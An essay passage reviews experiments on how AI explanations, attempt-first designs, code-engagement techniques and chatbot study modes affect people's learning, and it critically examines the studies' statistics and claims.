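Asking users to decide first can protect their judgement from the AI's influence. In teaching, a first attempt is also meant to show learners what they don't know before they read the explanation. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Math Education with Large Language Models* with about 1,200 people who practised high-school maths problems. Some had to attempt each problem before they saw the answer, and others saw the answer first. Some saw only the answer, while others also got an explanation from GPT-4, in either its usual style or that of a human tutor. Everyone then solved similar problems without help.

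People who had seen explanations did better on the test than people who had seen only answers, and the benefit was largest for those who had tried first. This fits the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, where people with plenty of time seemed to gain more from a chatbot when they got access to it late. But explanations also appeared to help people who read them before trying, so trying first was not essential.

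In figures listed by the review *LLMs4All* (2025), people who saw the answer and an explanation first were apparently 85% to 90% accurate in practice but only 50% to 60% accurate on the test. Solving a problem is easy just after reading the solution, and learners could mistake that ease for knowing how to solve it themselves.

In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People still learned more from these than from correct answers alone, though less than from correct explanations. People can learn a sound method from a worked example even when its arithmetic is wrong. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that all errors do so little harm, and an explanation that taught the wrong method would presumably do more harm.

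### Explaining and tracing code

Programming teachers worry that students will paste in code they don't understand. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed seven steps that students had to complete before using AI-written code. The steps included typing over the code, unscrambling its lines, fixing planted errors and explaining selected parts. The two most promising were Lead-and-Reveal, where students say what should happen next before they see each line, and Trace-and-Predict, where students follow the code as it runs and predict the values it will produce.

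In the first study, 82 students each used one of the seven designs or an ordinary assistant, then wrote similar programs alone. In the second, 42 students used improved versions of the two leading designs as well as the ordinary assistant, then filled in missing lines of code alone.

| | Unaided score, first study | Unaided score, second study | Time in training, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 31.5 | 57.6 | 8 minutes |
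| Lead-and-Reveal | 58.3 | 55.0 | 14 minutes |
| Trace-and-Predict | 54.1 | 64.3 | 21 minutes |

None of the differences in unaided scores was significant. The first study had only about ten students per design, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. But Lead-and-Reveal ranked first of the three designs in that study and last in the second, as we might expect if its early lead was mostly luck. During training, students did better on Trace-and-Predict's questions than on Lead-and-Reveal's (76% against 58%), but their unaided scores afterwards did not differ reliably.

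The abstract nevertheless calls Lead-and-Reveal the most effective technique. The main evidence is that students' confidence correlated slightly more strongly with their later scores under this technique (0.26) than with the ordinary assistant (0.16). The reported p-value of 0.017 fits 84 observations rather than 42, so the analysis apparently counted each student's two test tasks as independent. With 42 observations, a correlation of 0.26 would not be significant. The paper also does not report a test of whether the two correlations differed.

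The students' comments are a better guide to what might go wrong. One student found typing over code "extremely annoying", and several said planted errors confused them. With Lead-and-Reveal, some students who already had a different solution in mind had to guess what the AI was doing. Socratic questions frustrated one of Chen and Gero's participants for a similar reason.

### Study modes

The large AI companies now offer a version of this friction in ChatGPT's Study Mode, Claude's Learning Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, which ask the user questions before giving an answer. If the boiler owner asked why the pressure keeps dropping, a study mode might first ask what the owner thinks happens to the water in a sealed system and then offer a hint, whereas an ordinary chatbot would list the likely causes.

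According to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025), Study Mode leads learners through a problem with questions and hints, while Guided Learning explains ideas gradually and checks understanding. The Decoder describes Claude's version as asking follow-up questions and encouraging reflection. When Study Mode launched in 2025, it was a set of instructions given to the existing model, and The Decoder noted that this could lead to inconsistent results. OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

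Two company trials have since measured what students learned with these products. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from more than 300 college students preparing for exams. One group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, without AI summaries. The other two groups used different versions of Study Mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. Students offered Study Mode scored roughly 15% higher in microeconomics, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience, where some had technical problems.

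Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a longer and more thorough trial, followed 1,763 students in Sierra Leone for about two months. Half of the 48 classes used Guided Learning in some of their maths lessons, while the rest had ordinary lessons. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Guided Learning classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, though the uncertainty range was wide (0.03 to 0.49).

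Google also describes this gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. This implies that students in similar countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, which makes a moderate effect look very large when expressed in years. Students who were already good at maths benefited most. Based on the reported trend, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

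Neither trial had a group that used the same chatbot in its ordinary mode. The trials can therefore show that a package with a study mode beat having no AI, but not that it did so because the chatbot asked questions before giving answers. In Sierra Leone, the package also included pair work, class discussions and lessons that teachers had designed around the tool. Ghahramani (2026) writes for Google in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that the questions ensure that the "cognitive heavy lifting" stays with the student. The chat records show that Gemini gave direct solutions in only about 2% of its messages, but a student can answer a question without much thought.

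It is also unknown whether the gains last. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not published any long-term results. The company and its partners are studying nearly 20,000 Estonian students over several months, which should provide more evidence about lasting effects.

### When ordinary access helps

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning, which makes it more important to compare them with assistants that add friction. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool, with no added friction. On a test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, these students scored about 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for those who had not been allowed AI. A week later,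 the gap had narrowed to 54% versus 50%.

These students had a reason to learn, because they knew that tests were coming and that their payment depended on how well they did. Most used ChatGPT to explain things. The 9% of AI users who had it do the writing handed in better essays than the control group, but they had lost that advantage a week later, when they had to write alone. This group was only about seven people, so the comparison is very rough. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people earned nothing for a right answer, and most asked for answers directly. The difference in motive could explain much of the difference in results, though the tasks also differed.

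### Adults who just want the answer

Missed practice probably affects adults as well as students, since the fraction and logic-puzzle experiments were done with adults. Results from the workplace are mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. They also cite research by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts.

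The willingness to accept effort transfers less well. A student with an exam next month gains something from a hint that takes longer than an answer, while the boiler owner mostly wants the heating back on. If learning to fix the pressure takes ten minutes longer than following instructions and saves five minutes each time the problem returns, the owner breaks even after two more faults if they remember the lesson, or four if there is only an even chance that they will. The lesson could be worthwhile for a boiler that loses pressure every month, but not for a complaint letter they will write once in ten years.

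Learning the skill matters more if it lets people catch the assistant's mistakes. Bastani and colleagues point out that generative AI is fallible and that users must be able to check its output. Someone who can solve a problem alone is better placed to do that. However, none of these experiments tested whether people who had learned more went on to accept fewer of the assistant's wrong answers while still accepting its right ones. Unaided exam scores can't settle this, because someone who is able to check an answer may not bother to.

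The other obstacle is that users can often avoid the friction. Teachers in Sierra Leone decided when to use Guided Learning, and over the trial the share of students' questions that just sought a solution fell from 25% to 10%. But an adult at home can usually switch off a study mode or open another chatbot, and is most likely to do so when tired or running late. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect measures such as Socratic questioning to help only marginally. They argue that developers should train assistants to value people's long-term ability.

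A general assistant that did this would still need to know which skills a user wants to keep. It could ask once whether the user wants to learn the task or just get it done, and remember the answer. None of these experiments tested that, but it would direct the user's effort to tasks they have a reason to work at.
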